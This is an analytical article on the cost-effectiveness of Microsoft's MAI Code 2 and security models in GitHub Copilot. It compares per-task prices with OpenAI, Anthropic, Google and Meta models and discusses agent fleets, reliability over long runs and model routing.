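Willison's informal test, in which each model draws a pelican riding a bicycle, gives mixed evidence on whether GPT-6.2 Sol costs less per task than GPT-6.1 Sol. At maximum reasoning effort, the setting Microsoft used, the drawing cost 13.5 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol and 13.7 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol. At the "high" setting, the cost fell from 3.7 cents to 2.4 cents. The test used only one drawing per model at each setting, so it is weak evidence about the cost of coding tasks.

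Better performance could matter as much as lower token use. Suppose GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but completes three more tasks in every hundred than Code 2. GPT-6.2 Sol would then be cheaper overall than Code 2 at list price if repairing a failed task costs more than about $5. Copilot Pro users don't have this choice, because GitHub offers them Code 2 but not GPT-6.2 Sol.

OpenAI could also cut its prices again. The next table shows what it has charged for its Sol models since the summer, based on *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, and GitHub's price list. The last column shows what the 20-step checkout repair from the first section would cost at each set of prices, without surcharges.

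| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before 21 August | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.25 |

By late October, about two months after the first cut, the same tokens cost 69% less. The August cut alone lowered the cost of this job by 25%, and a cut of that size today would more than cancel Code 2's saving at list price. Outlook Business, citing Reuters, linked the August cut to growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese companies. Amazon's cloud customers got the lower price the same day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

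OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model even more. On 30 July, it cut GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output.

Microsoft's comparisons also leave out some close competitors. From May, Code 2's tokens will cost the same as those of GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model from late October that costs $1 for input and $5 for output. Willison quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders as saying that Terra is a bit worse than Sol at most things but much cheaper. Microsoft describes Code 2 the same way, so a test against Terra would be informative.

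Flash also has a new competitor in Meta's Muse Ember, which was released a week before Ignite. Ember's input and output prices match Luna's for shorter prompts. In Artificial Analysis' general tests, which Willison reproduces, Ember scored about 34 at 12 cents per task, while Luna scored about 24 at 10 cents, both at the "xhigh" effort setting. Beating Luna is therefore no longer enough to make a small model the best value. However, Copilot customers can't simply select Ember, because it isn't on GitHub's list.

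The advantage over Opus 5.5 is much safer. Anthropic cut its token prices by 20% when it replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5. If it made the same cut again and the next Opus also used half as many tokens, an average task would cost about $2.52, still four times as much as Code 2 at list price.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, is a more immediate threat to that comparison. Aleinikov gives its price as $3 for input and $15 for output. Artificial Analysis found that Neon performed about as well as Opus 5.5 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. If the same were true on Microsoft's benchmarks, Code 2 would cost about 10% as much per task as Neon now and 20% at list price. A buyer would still save a lot, but Opus would no longer be the right baseline for measuring the savings.

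### The security comparison

OpenAI has also replaced GPT-6 Astra, the model Microsoft compared with MAI Cyber 2 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 for input and $40 for output, 20% less than before. Cached input fell 60%, from $1 to $0.40, which helps long agent jobs most. If token use stayed the same, a 20-step checkout job would cost 34% less and a 100-step job 48% less.

For the same number of tokens, Cyber 2 Flash cost exactly 1% as much as the old Astra. It costs about 1.5% as much as the new Astra for the 20-step job and 1.9% for the 100-step job. Cyber 2 Flash probably used more tokens than Astra in Microsoft's tests, so Microsoft's claim of "less than 2%" may not hold against the new Astra.

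GPT-6.2 Sol may be a more serious competitor. Artificial Analysis found in November that it matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. If that ratio also applied to security work, a Microsoft model that costs 2% as much as Astra would cost about 13% as much as Sol, a saving of about 87% rather than 98%.

### Microsoft's own price cuts

Microsoft has cut its prices about as fast as OpenAI has. The table shows Microsoft's small coding models, with estimated prices for Code 2 Flash.

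| Model | Date | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | June 2026 | $0.75 | $4.50 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | August 2026 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| MAI Code 2 Flash, promotional price | November 2026 | about $0.05 | about $0.25 |
| MAI Code 2 Flash, list price | after the promotion | about $0.10 | about $0.50 |

Microsoft AI advertised the August model as "better, faster, at a quarter of the cost", which roughly matches the fall in token prices. Microsoft also said the model used 25% fewer tokens than its predecessor. Together, the lower prices and lower token use would reduce the cost of a task to about a fifth of what it was with the predecessor.

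Several of Microsoft's list prices are identical to OpenAI's. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash costs the same as GPT-5.6 Luna did after OpenAI's July cut, including $0.02 for cached input. MAI Cyber 2 Flash has the same list prices as GPT-6 Luna, and Code 2 will have the same input and output prices as GPT-6.1 Terra. Microsoft probably sets its list prices based on OpenAI's, then uses promotions to undercut them, though the matches could be coincidences, since vendors like round numbers. If Microsoft is following OpenAI's prices, its list prices are little evidence of its costs, and it will probably respond when OpenAI cuts prices again.

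Microsoft may well release a successor to Code 2 before the promotion ends. It released new coding models in June, August and November, and GitHub is retiring MAI-Code-1.1-Flash about four months after its release. A company that switches to Code 2 for the price will probably have to test a replacement fairly soon, which takes staff time that none of the cost-per-task figures include.

The price per token could fall to zero for some simple work. Microsoft AI's October update to the August model lets Copilot send eligible tasks to a copy running on the customer's own computer, with no charge for using the model. The customer needs a powerful enough computer and pays for the electricity.

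### Why the models may be cheap to run

Low prices last longer if they reflect low costs. Microsoft has disclosed several reasons why its models might be cheap to run, but most of these reasons concern models other than Code 2.

One reason is their design. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* lists 138 billion parameters, or weights, of which only 5 billion are active at a time. The model is a sparse mixture of experts, in which many layers contain a large number of separate blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router picks a few experts, and the model skips the rest.

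The model saves computation by using only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. As a rule of thumb, each active parameter requires about two arithmetic operations per token, so this model needs about 10 billion operations per token, compared with 276 billion if all its parameters were active.

Memory use doesn't fall in the same way. The router may choose different experts for the next token, so the server has to keep all 138 billion parameters in memory. At the usual 16 bits each, they take 276 GB. A company with few customers would pay for all that memory and leave much of it idle, while Microsoft can spread the cost over Copilot's many users.

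Microsoft has not published the size of Code 2. The closest guide may be MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model it released in June. The model's page on Microsoft's Azure site lists 35 billion active parameters out of roughly 1 trillion, about the same proportion as in MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. If Code 2 is similar, it needs about seven times as much computation per token as MAI-Code-1.1-Flash but is still cheap to run for its size.

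Sparse design helps explain how Microsoft can charge so little, but it isn't a lasting advantage. Most of the largest open-weight models use it, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably do too.

Training inside Copilot's harness could also lower costs by reducing token use. But it can't explain the saving over GPT-6.1 Sol, which seems to have used fewer tokens than Code 2.

Microsoft also designs its own chips, including Maia 200, which is built for inference (running a finished model rather than training one). According to Aleinikov, it produces 1.7 times as many tokens per watt, which would cut the electricity needed for each token by about 41%. But electricity is usually a small part of the cost of running a model. If it made up a tenth of the total cost, the total would fall by only about 4%.

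Maia 200 could be more valuable in other ways. Where power supply limits a data center's size, producing 1.7 times as many tokens per watt gives Microsoft up to 70% more tokens to sell. Microsoft also avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin on each chip, although it must pay to design its own. It is unclear how much Code 2 benefits, because Microsoft has not disclosed what share of the model's work runs on Maia 200.

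Microsoft doesn't have to pay another lab when a customer uses Code 2. When a customer uses Opus 5.5 in Copilot, part of what the customer pays goes to Anthropic, whose price has to cover its research and profit as well as computing.

The next table separates what Microsoft or others have reported from what remains a guess.

| Possible source of low cost | Reported | Not known for Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
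| Sparse design | parameter counts for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and MAI-Thinking-1 | total and active parameters |
| Training in the Copilot harness | training method for earlier coding models | how many tokens it saved |
| Maia 200 | 1.7 times as many tokens per watt | share of work on the chip, cost per token |
| No payment to another lab | Microsoft developed the model itself | what Microsoft pays per token for rival models |

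The best evidence that MAI models are cheaper for Microsoft to run comes from its other products. Microsoft reported that replacing an OpenAI image model in PowerPoint cut the cost of GPUs, the chips that run the models, by 84%. Switching to its own voice model in its contact center software cut GPU costs by 89%. These savings are in computing costs, not just list prices, but neither product uses a coding model.

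None of this proves that Microsoft makes money on Code 2. If running the model costs more than half its list price, Microsoft loses money on every token it sells during the promotion. Even if running it costs less than that, Microsoft still has to recover the cost of development. To use invented figures, if development cost $100 million and an average task costs 15 cents to run, Microsoft would need to sell about 630 million tasks at the promotional price to break even, or about 214 million at list price.

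### What Microsoft gains

Microsoft has reasons to keep Code 2 cheap even if the model earns little. The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio* described Copilot's reliance on OpenAI's models as a "structural dependency" that Microsoft had spent a year trying to reduce. With good models of its own, Microsoft can negotiate harder with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has an alternative if either raises prices or restricts supply.

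Microsoft's gain is less clear when a paying customer switches. Moving an average task from Opus 5.5 to Code 2 cuts the customer's bill from $6.31 to 31 cents. GitHub charges Anthropic's list price for Opus, so Microsoft's profit on Opus depends mostly on any discount it gets from Anthropic. If that discount is more than about 5%, Microsoft would earn less from the Code 2 task than from the Opus task, even if running Code 2 cost nothing. At Code 2's list price, the threshold would be about 10%. Microsoft could still earn more overall if lower prices led customers to run many more tasks.

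The benefit is much clearer where Microsoft pays for the tokens itself. This includes the free version of Copilot, software such as Microsoft 365 that it sells for a fixed fee per user, and the work of its own programmers. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft had begun canceling most of its direct licenses for Claude Code and moving engineers to GitHub Copilot CLI. Copilot CLI can still run Anthropic's models, so the move alone doesn't end Microsoft's payments to Anthropic, but it makes it easy to give engineers a cheaper model later.

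Microsoft also has some reason not to start an all-out price war. It owns part of OpenAI and resells its models, so it would bear some of the damage if OpenAI's prices collapsed.

Because Microsoft saves money by using its own models internally, it will probably keep developing cheap ones regardless of Copilot sales. But it doesn't have to keep them cheap for customers. The main thing discouraging a price rise is how easily customers can leave. Jones points out that developers can try Code 2 without rebuilding their tools, because it is already in Copilot. They can switch back to Sol from the same menu.

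Companies with customized models are less free to switch, because they can't take those models to OpenAI or Anthropic. Before investing in one, a company should negotiate a price that lasts well beyond May 2027.

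## Do always-on agents make price-performance decisive?

Price-performance is probably the deciding factor in which model a company should use for agents that do large amounts of routine work, if software can check the results. It matters much less when mistakes are expensive or people have to check everything.

### Microsoft's argument

In the Ignite announcement, Microsoft AI linked its low prices to customers who want to "run agents 24-7 doing real engineering work". Suleyman (2026), in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, had argued in July that the industry would next focus on token efficiency, after months of "tokenmaxxing", slang for using as many tokens as possible, and that most companies don't need a leading general-purpose model for every task. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, made the strongest claim about cost, calling token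 cost "the real constraint for defenders" in computer security because the work never stops and the volume of attacks is enormous.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Agents increasingly run around the clock, so companies' token use grows faster than their budgets.
2. Most of the work these agents do is routine.
3. A cheaper, specialized model does routine work nearly as well as the best general model.
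4. Therefore, cost per task decides which model a company uses for most of its work.

For the conclusion to hold, the small loss in quality must also cost a customer less than the customer saves on tokens, an assumption Microsoft leaves unstated.

Suleyman also argued for using several models because a company could lose access to any one of them through a security incident, a policy dispute or a geopolitical shift. He advised building systems in which every model is replaceable. Customers who do this can easily switch to a cheaper model, including from Microsoft's to another company's.

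### Are token bills outgrowing budgets?

GitHub's experience is good evidence that agents increase token use. Until 1 June 2026, Copilot customers paid by the request, so a quick question and an agent session lasting several hours could cost the same. GitHub (2026) said it would switch to charging for tokens because agentic use was "becoming the default" and the old system was "no longer sustainable". GitHub had been absorbing much of the extra cost. It had also paused self-service purchases of its Business plan, which suggests that heavy use had become a serious problem.

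The new billing gave Copilot customers a much stronger reason to care about cost per task. Under GitHub's announced terms, a Business subscription costs $19 a month and includes $19 of credits. At the average cost per task in Microsoft's tests, those credits cover about 61 tasks with MAI Code 2, 25 with GPT-6.1 Sol or 3 with Claude Opus 5.5. An agent that attempts 50 tasks a day would use up one person's monthly credits in a little over a day with Code 2, or in about an hour and a half with Opus.

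Usage-based pricing also made bills harder to forecast. Foley (2026), in *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*, quoted the analyst Rob Sanfilippo, who advised customers to watch the effect on their costs closely because charges now depend on things that are difficult to predict and control, such as the number of tokens a model processes.

Many companies seem to be spending more than they planned. *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026) reported that bills were rising even as tokens got cheaper. The investment firm Menlo Ventures found that companies spent 2.5 times their initial AI budgets in 2025, according to *Enterprise AI Spend Hits $176.8B as Projects Stall* (Blake, 2026). Menlo also put enterprise AI spending at $176.8 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion the year before. That total probably covers much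 more than tokens, and Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, benefits if people believe the market is growing fast.

Planned spending is growing far more slowly. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and found that their organizations planned to spend an average of $188 million on AI over the next 12 months. The average was $186 million a quarter earlier, according to PPC Land's *KPMG finds 49% cut AI agent rollouts when costs outran value* (2026).

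The evidence that cost already limits companies' use of AI is more mixed. In KPMG's survey, nearly half of large organizations had narrowed, delayed or paused their use of agents after operating costs began to exceed the value produced. But in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), only about 20% of respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had constrained their use of AI. McKinsey asked about AI in general and included smaller companies, which may explain part of the difference. It also found that 40% of large organizations were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, so costs have not stopped agent use from growing.

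The consulting firm EY found that companies were widely worried about the cost of AI but were not broadly pulling back from it. TechInformed's *Token costs change how companies spend on AI, EY finds* reports that over 80% of senior leaders at companies investing in AI said their organizations were concerned about token costs. Among those using tools billed by the token, 98% said the costs had made them reconsider some part of their approach. That category is very broad, since it would include a company that only changed who gets access to a tool.

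Microsoft is therefore right that token bills are outgrowing budgets at many companies, but the surveys don't show that cost is the main limit at most of them.

### A fleet of 100 agents

Suppose a company runs 100 coding agents, and each attempts 50 tasks a day, or about one every 29 minutes. Together, they attempt 150,000 tasks in 30 days. The table applies the average costs and pass rates from Microsoft's tests to this workload.

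| Model | Monthly bill | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2, promotional price | $46,350 | 55,200 |
| MAI Code 2, list price | $92,700 | 55,200 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $114,150 | 53,850 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $945,900 | 52,050 |

At this scale, the model's price determines how many agents a company can afford. A company could run 100 agents on Code 2 during the promotion for the same money as about 5 on Opus or about 41 on Sol. Few companies would pay an extra $900,000 a month to avoid 3,150 failures.

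Some people already spend far more than this. Cawley (2026), in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*, reported that Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, claimed to have used $10 million of tokens in a month at OpenAI's expense. That would pay for more than ten of these fleets running on Opus. It is an extreme case, and most companies couldn't spend like that for long.

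A cheap model also limits losses when spending gets out of control. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organizations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that exceeded approved cost limits. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reported that 21% of enterprises had no way to stop such spending in real time. Running the whole fleet for five days longer than intended would cost about $158,000 with Opus and $7,700 with Code 2. Copilot customers can avoid the problem by setting a spending cap.

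However, repairing failed tasks could cost far more than tokens. At $25 each, repairs would add $1.38 million a month with Code 2 and $1.30 million with Opus, cutting Code 2's saving from 95% to 37%.

Those figures assume that the company already knows which tasks failed. If people spent five minutes checking each of the 150,000 results, the work would take 12,500 hours a month, or about 78 full-time jobs. A company that couldn't hire that many reviewers would have to run fewer agents, however cheap the tokens were.

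Companies may be tempted to let the reviews become a formality. Blake reports that the software consultancy Thoughtworks warned in November about "human in the loop theater", in which people approve agents' work without really examining it. Thoughtworks also named controlling running costs as a core difficulty in using agents, so it agrees with Microsoft on that point. Agents that run all night are most useful where automated tests can do nearly all the checking.

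### Falling prices and rising bills

The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, Roodman and Bye (2026) reported for the research group Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the decline as about 47% per quarter.

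None of the five benchmarks tests coding agents, so prices for that work may be falling at a different rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall in prices at 5- to 10-fold. It also cites earlier research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

Given this trend, Microsoft's price advantage can be roughly measured in months. If coding costs fell 13-fold a year, the industry would take about 14 months to close the gap between Code 2 and Opus 5.5. The gap with Sol would last about four months, or one month at Code 2's list price. If costs fell 5-fold a year, the gap with Opus would last about 22 months and the gap with Sol about seven. The price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that a customer who can wait will eventually get much of the saving from another company.

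Lower prices do not necessarily reduce bills, because customers may use more tokens. If the price of a task halves and a company runs three times as many tasks, its bill rises by 50%. Companies also tend to move to better models instead of buying the same performance for less. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) describes how quickly use has grown.

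Cheap models could allow the number of agents to grow much more. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarized Epoch AI's estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist. This is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models.

AI companies are paying for more computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and says this spending is growing fourfold a year. But that is weaker evidence about customers, since Anthropic also uses computing to develop new models.

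Microsoft's argument therefore holds even if prices fall, as long as companies keep finding more work for agents. Microsoft's lead is less secure, because customers whose agents run all year have the most reason to switch whenever a cheaper model appears.

### Is most of the work routine?

Microsoft has published little evidence on how much of an agent's coding work is routine. Its best-known figure, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash's 90% share of the tasks in MDASH, comes from security. Suleyman and Gallot presented that share as a design goal and an upper limit, and it may not apply to programming. MDASH splits its work among more than 100 specialized agents, many of which probably have small, well-defined jobs, while a programmer's request can be much broader. The share of tasks is also a poor measure of the share of value, because the hardest 10% might include the most dangerous flaws.

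The saving was also smaller than the Ignite figures suggest. In their subtitle, Suleyman and Gallot promise security "at half the cost" compared with Microsoft's previous combination of models in MDASH, which already included a small model, GPT-5.4 mini. A company that already sends easy work to cheap models may therefore save far less from a new specialized model than one that uses an expensive model for everything.

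There is better evidence that cheap models can do routine work well. Suleyman reported that developers using Visual Studio Code accepted code from MAI-Code-1-Flash 10% more often than code from GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's median token use was also 10% lower. These results come from everyday use, so they may be more informative than a benchmark. But the rivals were also small models, so the results don't show how often a cheap model can replace the best one.

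Some customers seem to think price-performance can often be decisive. In *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore*, Landymore (2026) reported in August that customers' spending on Anthropic's flagship was leveling off as cheaper models proved capable. According to Martindale, mid-range models deliver 90% of the flagships' performance at a sixth of the cost. Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place* was favorable to Microsoft, partly because the company can use its models across its own products.

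A good average can hide a serious weakness. Code 2, for example, has trouble with questions about large codebases, so a company whose routine work consists of such questions shouldn't rely on the average.

### Small errors over long runs

Reliability matters more as an agent's work gets longer. Suppose an agent must complete n steps, has the same chance r of getting each one right, and can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of finishing correctly is rⁿ. The table compares two agents whose values of r differ by only half a percentage point.

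| Steps | 99% reliable per step | 99.5% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% |

The better agent succeeds about 1.1 times as often over 20 steps and more than 12 times as often over 500. Real agents do better than this because they can catch and correct some mistakes, for example when a test fails. But they can also build on an early mistake for hours without noticing it.

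The same thing happens when one task depends on another. If ten tasks had to succeed in a row without checks or retries, Code 2 would complete all ten about 1.0% of the time and Opus about 1.4%, based on their average pass rates in Microsoft's tests. Opus's relative lead grows from 3% on one task to 39% on all ten, though neither model would be good enough for the job.

The result is very different if reliable checks let the model retry each task until it passes. Assuming the same chance of success on every attempt, completing all ten tasks would cost an average of about $5 with Code 2 and $97 with Opus. A less reliable model needs some extra attempts, but Code 2 is cheap enough to make many of them. Without reliable checks, a company could save money on tokens and end up with nothing usable.

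TrustList also reports Microsoft's admission that it has not yet tuned its coding models for very long jobs. That limitation weakens its pitch for round-the-clock agents unless those agents work through a queue of short, separate tasks. An agent that fixes 50 small bugs a day can start each one with a new transcript, so an error in one need not affect the next. Microsoft's benchmarks are reasonably relevant to that kind of work, but they are weak evidence about an agent that spends a week redesigning a payment system.

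Short tasks are also much cheaper than one long run. The checkout agent from the first section uses 580,000 input tokens for a 20-step job, so 50 separate jobs take 29 million. If it did the same 1,000 steps in one transcript, it would process about 1 billion input tokens, 35 times as many. The last request would contain about 2 million tokens, more than many models can accept, so the harness would have to summarize the transcript along the way.

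### When a better result is worth the money

On valuable tasks, the cost of the model can be trivial. If fixing a fault in an online shop is worth $10,000, Opus's 2.1-point lead over Code 2 in pass rate is worth $210, or 35 times the extra $6 an Opus attempt costs. If the task is a documentation fix worth $20, the lead is worth 42 cents, and Code 2 is the better choice. These examples use average pass rates, but the gap could be much wider on a difficult fault.

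A cheaper model may also be the better choice for security, though this is less obvious because missing a serious flaw might cost a company millions of dollars. Most of the code that defenders search contains no serious flaw, and they don't know in advance where the flaws are. If a model costs 2% as much per task, the same budget covers 50 times as many searches. A defender who can afford to examine only a small part of the company's code with an expensive model may find more flaws by examining all of it with a cheap one.

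Suleyman and Gallot's claim that token cost is the main constraint is therefore plausible for large organizations with a lot of unexamined code. Once the cheap model has searched everything, money may be better spent on a stronger model for the most sensitive parts. Some defenders are limited instead by how fast people can decide which repairs are urgent and install them without breaking anything.

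### Sending only the hard tasks to an expensive model

Microsoft's answer to these objections is model routing. If a company can identify difficult or valuable work in advance, it can send that work to a stronger model instead of accepting a cheap model's weaknesses.

The next table applies the 90% figure from MDASH to the fleet of coding agents, with Code 2 at its promotional price.

| How the company divides 150,000 tasks | Monthly bill |
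|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 does everything | about $946,000 |
| Code 2 does 90%, Opus does 10% | about $136,000 |
| The same split, but hard tasks cost three times the average on Opus | about $325,000 |
| The same split at average cost, but the router also sends a tenth of the routine tasks to Opus | about $217,000 |
| Code 2 does 90%, Sol does 10% | about $53,000 |

Routing keeps most of the saving. Even if the hard tasks cost three times the average, the bill is about two thirds lower than with Opus alone.

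But routing also makes the cheap model's price less important. In the simple 90/10 split, Opus accounts for about $95,000 of the $136,000 bill. If Code 2 were free, the company would save about $42,000 a month, slightly less than the $47,000 or so it would save if the cost of an Opus task fell by half. A company that has already moved its routine work to a cheap model should therefore look carefully at which expensive model it uses for the rest. If Sol could do the hard tasks, the bill would fall by more than 60%.

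The router also has to estimate a task's difficulty before there is a result. If it overestimates, the company pays Opus prices for simple work. If it underestimates, the bill goes down but more tasks fail. For example, mistakenly sending a fifth of the 15,000 hard tasks to Code 2 would save the company about $18,000 on tokens, but it would lose money overall if those 3,000 mistakes cost it more than $6 each on average.

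Smith saw Microsoft's Ignite announcements as part of a shift toward managing AI coding as company infrastructure. They included routing, central controls for administrators, and sandboxes where agents can work without affecting other systems. Managing agents this way lets administrators set a cheap default model and allow exceptions, so programmers don't have to compare prices for every task.

Customers should also ask who writes the router's rules. When Microsoft pays for the tokens, as in products it sells for a fixed fee, it has a financial reason to choose its own models even if a rival's would do the job better. Customers can test for this by sending a random sample of routine tasks to a second model and comparing the pass rates.
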